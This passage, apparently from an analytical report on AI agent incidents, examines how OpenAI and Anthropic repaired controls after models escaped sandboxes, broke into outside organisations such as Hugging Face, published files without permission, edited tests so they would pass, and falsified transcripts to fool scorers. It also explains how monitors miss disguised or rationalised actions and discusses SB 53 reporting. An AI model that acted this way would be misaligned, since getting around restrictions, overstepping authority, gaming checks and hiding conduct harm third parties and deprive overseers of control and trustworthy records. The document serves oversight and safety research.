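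Even a company with complete records can miss cases. Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four such tests, all built by the same outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). An earlier review had missed the fourth (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*), which means it missed at least a quarter of the cases Anthropic was looking for.

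The rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, means very little and doesn't measure how often agents exceed their authority. The search looked for one unusual kind of failure, and most transcripts probably had nothing to do with cybersecurity tests.

An automated monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can also miss cases in which the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made the actions look justified.

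The incidents that people do find also all disrupted something: a service stopped, data vanished, or traffic took a strange route. If an agent quietly changes the expected answer in a test, the program keeps running and the tests pass, so nobody has a reason to look. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Other operators could do the same by reading a random sample of ordinary sessions, including those that raised no alert.

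## How recorded attempts have been used to change controls, and whether the changes worked

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of using unauthorised changes, or blocked attempts at them, to repair controls. Both companies are candid about what went wrong but give few before-and-after measurements. One of OpenAI's repairs lasted less than two days.

### From a log entry to a tested repair

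Take the date-conversion job again, in which the agent changed a test's expected answer to match the program's wrong output. The programmer's team could handle it like this:

1. The team preserves the evidence before restoring the test. It copies the log and the altered files to a place the agent can't write to, along with the model version, the exact request and the permissions in force. Without these, nobody can repeat the session.
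2. It reconstructs the sequence. The agent tried two honest repairs, edited the test only after both had failed, and then ran the tests.
3. It classifies the change with one of the schemes described earlier. The edit was an unauthorised modification of a protected file, and the harm was low because nobody had shipped the program.
4. It names the control that failed. The harness runs edits inside the project folder without a check, so the permission checker never received this one. A better checker would have made no difference.
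5. It changes something. There are at least four candidates:

| What to change | Possible repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Make the test folder read-only for the agent's account | Blocks edits that the user wants |
| Rule | Send edits to test files to the permission checker | The checker will miss some |
| Task | Add "don't change the tests; tell me if one looks wrong" | The agent may ignore or forget it |
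| Model | Train it to report failure instead of changing tests | Only the developer can do this, and the effects are hard to predict |

6. It tests the repair. The team chooses the read-only folder and makes no other change yet, so that it can tell what caused any improvement. These are invented results:

| Test | Old permission | New permission |
|---|---|---|
| The same job, replayed 20 times | Agent changed the test in 8 runs | Agent tried in 9 runs and failed each time |
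| 30 unseen jobs with a similar temptation | Agent changed what the tests checked in 11 | Agent did so in 2 |
| 200 ordinary jobs | No wanted edits blocked | Wanted edits blocked in 12 |

The lock stopped every replayed attempt, but in two of the 30 unseen jobs, the agent changed a helper file that the tests load from another folder, so the lock needs to cover that file too. The lock also interfered with 12 ordinary jobs in which the user had asked for a new or corrected test. The team could let users unlock a named test for one job. It would then need new unseen jobs for the next round, because the first 30 have now influenced the design.

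Replaying the task with the old permission matters because an agent may act differently each time. With the old permission, this agent changed the test in only 8 of 20 replays, so a repair that did nothing would look successful 60% of the time if it were tested with a single replay.

A run of clean results also has limits. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results:

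p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 14% for 20 clean runs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. The calculation matters more for a language-model checker or a new sentence in the prompt, which may work in one run and fail in the next, than for a file lock, which blocks every write to the files it covers.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI went through most of this cycle with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that a limited group of staff had been using the model under monitoring when it began taking unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

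In both of the main examples, the model got past technical restrictions to continue its task. In one, its instructions conflicted. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model submitted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, so no corrective control could have made the results private again. Six successive record-setting entries cited the submission.

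Earlier models had given up when they reached the same restriction. Persistence makes an imperfect control much weaker. If a checker misses 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three attempts, 65% after ten and 96% after thirty. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that learns from each refusal may have a higher chance of getting through than this.

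OpenAI made four changes before restoring access:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It found that improvement on these led to safer behaviour in real use.
- It trained the model to retain instructions, because its models had become worse at remembering them in long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable when the result would not be. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue it if the alarm was false.
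- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that staff judged all the misses low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access and after several weeks had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

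This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much the repair achieved. OpenAI didn't report how many replays it ran or give any rates, so the size of the increase behind "considerably more" is unknown. The company acknowledges that the model didn't always attempt the same action again, partly because of randomness and partly because staff couldn't reconstruct each situation perfectly. OpenAI also tested the safeguards on the same cases that had inspired them. And because it changed the model, the monitor and the users' tools together, readers can't tell what effect each change had.

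The low-severity label can also understate the risk of an attempt. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out before doing anything. Grading such an attempt by its outcome ignores the harm that was avoided only by luck, so a team that wants to learn from near misses should also record what the command would have done.

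False alarms were evidently a problem. OpenAI describes its first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. It has not published a false-alarm rate from before or after the tuning.

### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Anthropic's repair of Claude Code's permission checker was better tested. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations for stopping them.

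Anthropic fixed the checker mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination. The same command can be routine for one destination and a leak for another, so the checker could not have judged it from the command alone.

Apollo then retested the checker on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

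The unseen set matters because a developer can fix known attacks without fixing the weakness behind them. In the extreme case, Anthropic could have listed the shared commands in the checker's instructions. The checker would then have scored perfectly on those commands and no better on anything else. Because it also improved on the unseen set, the repair must have made it better more generally. But Apollo wrote both sets, and they probably resemble each other more than either resembles real accidents.

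Reporting the lost catches was also good practice. Applying the two percentages to 1,000 imaginary attacks, with an initial miss rate of 12%, gives roughly this result:

| | Caught after the repair | Missed after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed before | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Caught before | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The final miss rate of 7.8% is close to the published 7%, allowing for rounding and for Anthropic's overall figure combining the two sets.

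Some attacks would switch between caught and missed without any repair, because Claude Code's checker doesn't always give the same verdict on the same action. But inconsistency alone should switch about as many attacks from caught to missed as from missed to caught. Here, about three times as many went from missed to caught as the reverse.

Chance could explain that difference if there were few attacks, and Anthropic didn't publish the number. With 1,000 attacks, the split would be 60 to 18, which would be very strong evidence of improvement. With 100, it would be about 6 to 2, and an unchanged checker would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

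More importantly, Anthropic didn't report the false-block rate, which is how often the checker blocked authorised changes. Extra facts about the environment should help the checker tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones, but without that rate readers can't tell whether they did or just made it block more of both.

Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The test therefore provides little evidence about the most common problem in earlier sections, an agent misjudging the scope of an ordinary request.

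### A repair that lasted 47 hours

OpenAI made its largest set of changes after a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for solutions to the test. According to its technical report, OpenAI had already noticed related behaviour and tried to stop it.

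On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a shared internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a shared login and blocked the routes they knew about.

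The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the repair would have passed a test that simply replayed recorded attempts. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again by a different route. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity behind it until 19 July.

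Two controls had failed, and responders addressed only one. They closed the known technical gaps, but the agents still had a service they could use to escape. Responders did not address the weak response process. People had received an alert eleven days before the second escape began and had let the run continue.

The monitor for long-running sessions might have helped, but OpenAI had left those safeguards off in the hacking test to measure the models' full ability. When it disclosed the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced strict limits on its research infrastructure, accepting that they would slow research somewhat. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage.

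### August's repairs and September's failure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced broader changes. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of code that models write and of the network connections of higher-risk jobs, so that breaking one part should not be enough to reach the internet.

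It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies fail-safe defaults to human decisions by making a pause the default, whereas in June a run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

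OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company claims in its technical report that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tested the monitor on the same incident that prompted the expansion of monitoring.

On 20 September, an unplanned test on a new case occurred while OpenAI was training an agent on a search task using a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had relied on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. According to the company, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring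 would detect any attempt that succeeded.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took 11 days, so most of the exposure now came from the delay in stopping the run. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

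### From September to "Managing frontier AI risk"

OpenAI had by then also changed how staff report such behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case for review. The company aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The disclosures included two occasions when models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, one in October and one in January. If staff had reported the October upload through a similar process, the company might have added a control before January.

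OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover the investigation of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards.

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment for training and evaluation. The company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The same broad kinds of failure had occurred in July, when OpenAI was not looking for them. This search was roughly comparable to Apollo's work on auto mode. The July repair had no such search before the hacking tests resumed. Other flaws may remain,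 as Anderson's panel warned.

A fix for the shutdown that had failed came in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too. Because the 35 seconds begin with the decision, Control Room would have greatly shortened September's exposure but done little about the 11 days in July when nobody had decided to stop the models.

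OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups these controls into three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

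Over four months, the repairs went from closing particular routes to removing the internet connection altogether, much as AISI limited internet access after its own incident. Removing the connection is probably the most important improvement, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the next route. However, a model trained on a stored copy of the web can't practise on the live web.

### Does patching leave the tendency in place?

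Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's pause and its candour about the long-running model, but thought the repair missed the main problem, which was that the model had tried to get around restrictions to finish its task. The new safeguards mostly caught these attempts. He doubts that forgotten instructions explain much of this behaviour. He argues that a more capable model with the same tendency will find holes that nobody has patched, and compares repeated patching to "sitting on a time bomb".

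Invented figures show why this matters even when a patch works:

| | Attempts per 1,000 jobs | Attempts that succeed | Successes if a new hole lets half through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 40 | 20 | – |
| After repairing a permission | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| After reducing the tendency | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both repairs cut successful attempts by 90%, but the first leaves the operator much more exposed to the next vulnerability. OpenAI's replay measured how well the safeguards caught misaligned actions. Mowshowitz had hoped the model would attempt fewer of them, but the replay provides no figures on that.

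The July repair at OpenAI supports his objection, since agents found another route within two days. In a later interview with the journalist Alex Heath, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI argues for gradual deployment because no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do, and test conditions never quite match real use. It gives a model to a small group under close monitoring, pauses when something goes wrong, and uses the failures to build better tests before widening access. The long-running model is a fair example, because the earlier tests had missed its behaviour and OpenAI found it while access was still limited.

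Mowshowitz agrees that small steps produce early warnings, but disagrees about what a developer should do with them. He thinks gradual deployment can work if the developer uses a warning to find out why the model made the attempt. A developer that only closes the hole and resumes will get another warning from the next model, perhaps a more damaging one. He suggests that frequent attempts may mean a training run has failed and the developer should start again, though he concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

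I think Mowshowitz is right about developers, but the objection is weaker for a company that uses someone else's model. The company can't retrain the model, so it mostly has to rely on permissions, rules and clearer requests. It can still choose broad repairs over narrow ones, and count attempts as well as successes. If attempts stay frequent after several repairs, the company has good reason to give the model less access or switch to another.

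### Why repairing a permission is less risky than retraining

**Retraining a model to avoid setting off a detector may teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to disguise their intentions in their written reasoning.

Fixing a permission avoids most of this problem because it doesn't change the model. When the programmer's team makes the test folder read-only, the agent isn't rewarded for disguising an edit. Disguise wouldn't help anyway, because the file system blocks every write from the agent's account. A detector has to recognise bad actions, so it becomes less useful if the model gets better at making them look ordinary.

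Agents may still learn to get around the controls. An agent can learn from refusals within a session, and OpenAI found that its long-running model could learn the blind spots of an approval system. A developer might also later train models in the repaired environment. If a model gets around the controls there and earns a reward for finishing the task, training will strengthen that behaviour.

A developer that wants to retrain can at least keep some incidents and detectors out of training and use them only for testing. If it has records of 50 attempts and trains on 30, good results on those 30 could mean that the model has learned to stay within limits generally, or only in those situations. The other 20 are a fairer test, as long as nobody uses them to adjust the training.

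## How this work differs from monitoring for deliberate concealment

Most of the controls described so far work whether or not the agent is honest. A read-only test folder stops an edit by an agent that misread the request, and it also stops one by an agent that is trying to fool the programmer. Some researchers look for the dishonesty itself. They want to know whether a model is hiding its conduct or aims from the people who oversee it, which is a different job in four ways:

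| | Controlling unauthorised changes | Monitoring for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the user or operator authorise this change? | Is the model hiding something? |
| Evidence | Tool calls, the state of the system before and after, and the permissions in force | The model's written reasoning, its statements, and its behaviour in different settings |
| Assumption | The records are complete, and the agent can't alter them | The agent may influence what observers find |
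| Usual response | Repair a permission, rule or task | Investigate the model, and perhaps retrain or withdraw it |

The difference in assumptions causes most of the difficulty. Comparing a test file's hash with the approved one gives the same result whatever the agent writes about its edit, but an auditor who reads the agent's explanation has to consider that the agent may have written it to reassure a reader. Classifying changes without reference to intent, as Wang, Zhang and Shao do for harness tampering, avoids this problem but can't show whether the agent was trying to hide something.

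### Two kinds of checker and four cases

Claude Code's permission checker receives none of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic notes that, as a side effect, the checker can still catch a model that conceals its real reasoning when the action breaks a rule. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a model whose action looks harmless but whose reasoning reveals bad intent, so Anthropic treats the two as complementary.

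Suppose the agent in the date-conversion job wants the tests to pass without fixing the fault. It has permission to edit the program but not the test:

| Aim | Action | What the agent does | Check on actions | Monitor that reads reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unauthorised | Writes that changing the expected answer is quicker, and edits the test | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Hidden | Unauthorised | Writes that the test needs tidying, and changes the expected answer | Can catch it | May miss it |
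| Open | Authorised | Writes that it will make the program return whatever the test expects, and does so | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Hidden | Authorised | Makes the same change to the program, but describes it as support for an unusual date | Misses it | May miss it |

When an agent hides its aim but its action is authorised, the programmer needs another method. Running the program on dates that aren't in the tests would reveal the fault, but not whether the agent left it there on purpose. To find that out, a researcher could compare how the agent behaves when it expects a careful review and when it expects none.

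Agents can cheat through authorised changes, as the newer Claude models in Ghosh's tests did by writing special answers into their own programs.

### Four intrusions into real systems

Anthropic has since compared both kinds of checker on real incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The paper covers the four hacking exercises in which Anthropic's search of its transcripts found that models had reached the internet by mistake. In each, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's system. The instructions said the model had no internet access and didn't state which systems were in scope.

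- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all security companies' scanners, and the model used a leaked login from one of them to enter a company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
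- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic judged the models reckless because they kept pursuing the task when it could cause harm. It also judged their reasoning biased because they explained away evidence that the targets were real. It found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the exercise.

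It then ran two existing safeguards over the records of three of the incidents. One was auto mode's checker. The other was an after-the-fact monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions:

| Model | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the monitor that reads reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
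| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet was a simulation. When Anthropic removed only this reasoning from the record, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. So sincere but badly biased reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, just as lying can.

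Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because the session looked like an ordinary exercise, which the checker has instructions to allow.

Each checker was useful where the other was weak, which supports the argument that they complement each other. But three incidents are far too few to estimate how well the pair would do in general. If each checker missed 20% of incidents and the misses were independent, only 4% of incidents would get past both. If they missed the same incidents, 20% would. Some overlap seems likely because both checkers use Claude models.

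The incidents also needed both kinds of response. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so one response is to repair access. It also investigated how it had trained Mythos 5. It had made two versions of the model, and had trained one of them on some impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it didn't find a single root cause.

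### How good is the evidence that nothing was hidden?

Anthropic has much stronger evidence about what the models did than about what they believed. The researchers had transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning from runs lasting 10 to 34 hours, and found no attempt to cover anything up. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times in all, which doesn't look like the behaviour of a model with a secret plan. However, Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the material and couldn't check all the results by hand, and it has examined the Opus 4.6 case only briefly.

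Anthropic has already changed its view of the models' beliefs once. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. About six weeks later, Anthropic accepted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

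For Mythos 5, the later assessment used several other tests:

- **Evidence out of context.** Researchers showed each tool output to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.
- **Questions during the task.** They stopped the recording at various points and asked whether the actions could affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read.
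- **Edited records.** They added signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan, and let it continue. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of them.
- **Internal activity.** They used an experimental tool that turns a model's internal activity into a description in words. Of 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, 44 produced a description suggesting that they were real.

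Of these tests, the private-note test came closest to finding concealment. Mythos 5 was more candid when it expected no reader, which means it was adjusting its answers to its audience, and Anthropic accepts that it may have been suppressing its concerns. However, the effect was small, and the model still denied any harm in most private answers. Anthropic also calls the evidence from the tool that describes internal activity weak, because the tool can invent things.

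Together, the tests give good reason to doubt the model's reasoning, but they don't show whether it was misleading others or doing something like deceiving itself. Either would explain why it recognises evidence in isolation but dismisses it during a task. Anthropic was also judging its own models. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, which could reach a different conclusion.

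Opus 4.7's case is easier to interpret. When researchers questioned it, its answers were usually that the company was real and that it had permission to attack, but it withdrew the claim of permission every time they asked who had granted it. In reruns, it acted against the company 69% of the time with the original record and 67% with extra evidence that the company was real. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and those actions were mostly harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. This looks like a mistake about authorisation, which a clear statement of scope would address even if nobody settled what the model believed.

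### When an agent alters the log

Both kinds of work cover unauthorised changes to logs, because an agent that modifies a log without permission may also be trying to hide something.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented example. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale.

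Many of the agents tried to trick an automated scorer because they had received impossible tasks and wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. In every case the investigators found, the agents' reasoning was about tricking the scorer, not people. The agents also showed little interest in changing the record of their reasoning, where they often described the plan openly.

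Under a broad definition, this was concealment, because the agents were trying to hide their conduct from a program that they expected to judge it. But it is weaker evidence of a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff than the 7% figure might suggest. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless after a public challenge. That is a clearer case, because the agent was responding to people.

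An operator can fix the log without knowing whether the agent meant to conceal anything, by having the harness record what actually ran and keeping that record where the agent can't write. A false entry misleads a human investigator just as badly if the agent wrote it for a scorer. The motive matters for deciding what to do about the model. An agent that deletes old logs because a user asked it to free up disk space has made an unauthorised change, perhaps a serious one, but nobody would retrain it to be less deceptive on that evidence alone.

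Unauthorised changes are easier to study when the logs are a complete record of what the agent did. Once an agent has falsified some entries, an auditor can no longer assume that the rest are complete. Wijk and colleagues also warn that their data left out a small fraction of the activity and that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The true share of falsified transcripts could therefore be higher or lower than 7%.

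### Quiet logs and planted tests

A month without alerts is good evidence against frequent open attempts, if the monitor works reasonably well. It is poor evidence against hidden ones. Suppose an operator starts with the beliefs in the table below, and that a model that oversteps makes ten attempts a month. The monitor catches each open attempt with a probability of 50% and each disguised one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and raises no false alarms. The chance of a month with no alerts is then:

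Open attempts: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Disguised attempts: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Bayes' rule gives the operator's new beliefs after a quiet month:

| The model... | Before the month | After no alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within its limits | 80% | 89.8% |
| Oversteps openly | 10% | 0.01% |
| Oversteps and disguises it | 10% | 10.2% |

After the quiet month, the operator can almost rule out open attempts but is no less worried about disguised ones. These figures are invented, although Anthropic's monitor did flag roughly 50% of Mythos 5's actions without the model's reasoning and roughly 1% with it.

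Operators can test a monitor by planting known violations and counting how many it finds, but the result applies only to similar conduct. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted cases, and half of the real violations resemble them, its overall detection rate could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, because the test doesn't measure how well it detects the other half.

Anthropic's own tests had a gap of this kind. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Once it knew to simulate such an exercise, the harmful behaviour was easy to find. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

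Planted tests have another weakness when used to detect concealment, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In Anthropic's new exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

A file lock is easier to test than a monitor for deliberate concealment, because the lock should refuse every write from the agent's account whether or not the agent suspects a test.

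### What California requires developers to report

The distinction between hidden and open attempts also matters in law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

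| What happens | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or removes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Actual harm; the law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
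| A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour |

Only the provision on deception applies before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. If an agent openly switches off a control and causes no such harm, the developer doesn't have to report it as a critical safety incident, however many times the agent tries. If the agent disguises the same action, the developer may have to report it.

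Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that even the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside the definition. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish the task, and it was even harder to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services added that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

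The hearing took place 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about falsified transcripts. Those findings strengthen the case for deception but may not change the answer. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and a court would have to decide whether tricking an automated scorer counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk would also still have to be met.

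Anthropic's four intrusions probably fall outside the definition too, since the company found no concealment and reported no injuries. They were still break-ins at real organisations that had no part in the exercises.

The deadline makes a test based on deception awkward. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its first account of what its models believed, and parts of the question are still open. A developer can usually establish much sooner whether anyone authorised an action, because that depends on the request, the permissions and the log. Arnold and Llerena argue that deception should be enough to require a report, but that unexpected events and failures of safety or security should require one too. This would produce many more reports, so they suggest keeping the requirements light and letting developers combine less urgent cases in periodic reports.

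SB 53 partly covers open attempts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and this requirement doesn't mention deception. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months, but a summary can describe the overall risk without listing any particular attempt. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way California does, so a developer in any of the three states could log many undisguised attempts without having to report any of them as an incident.
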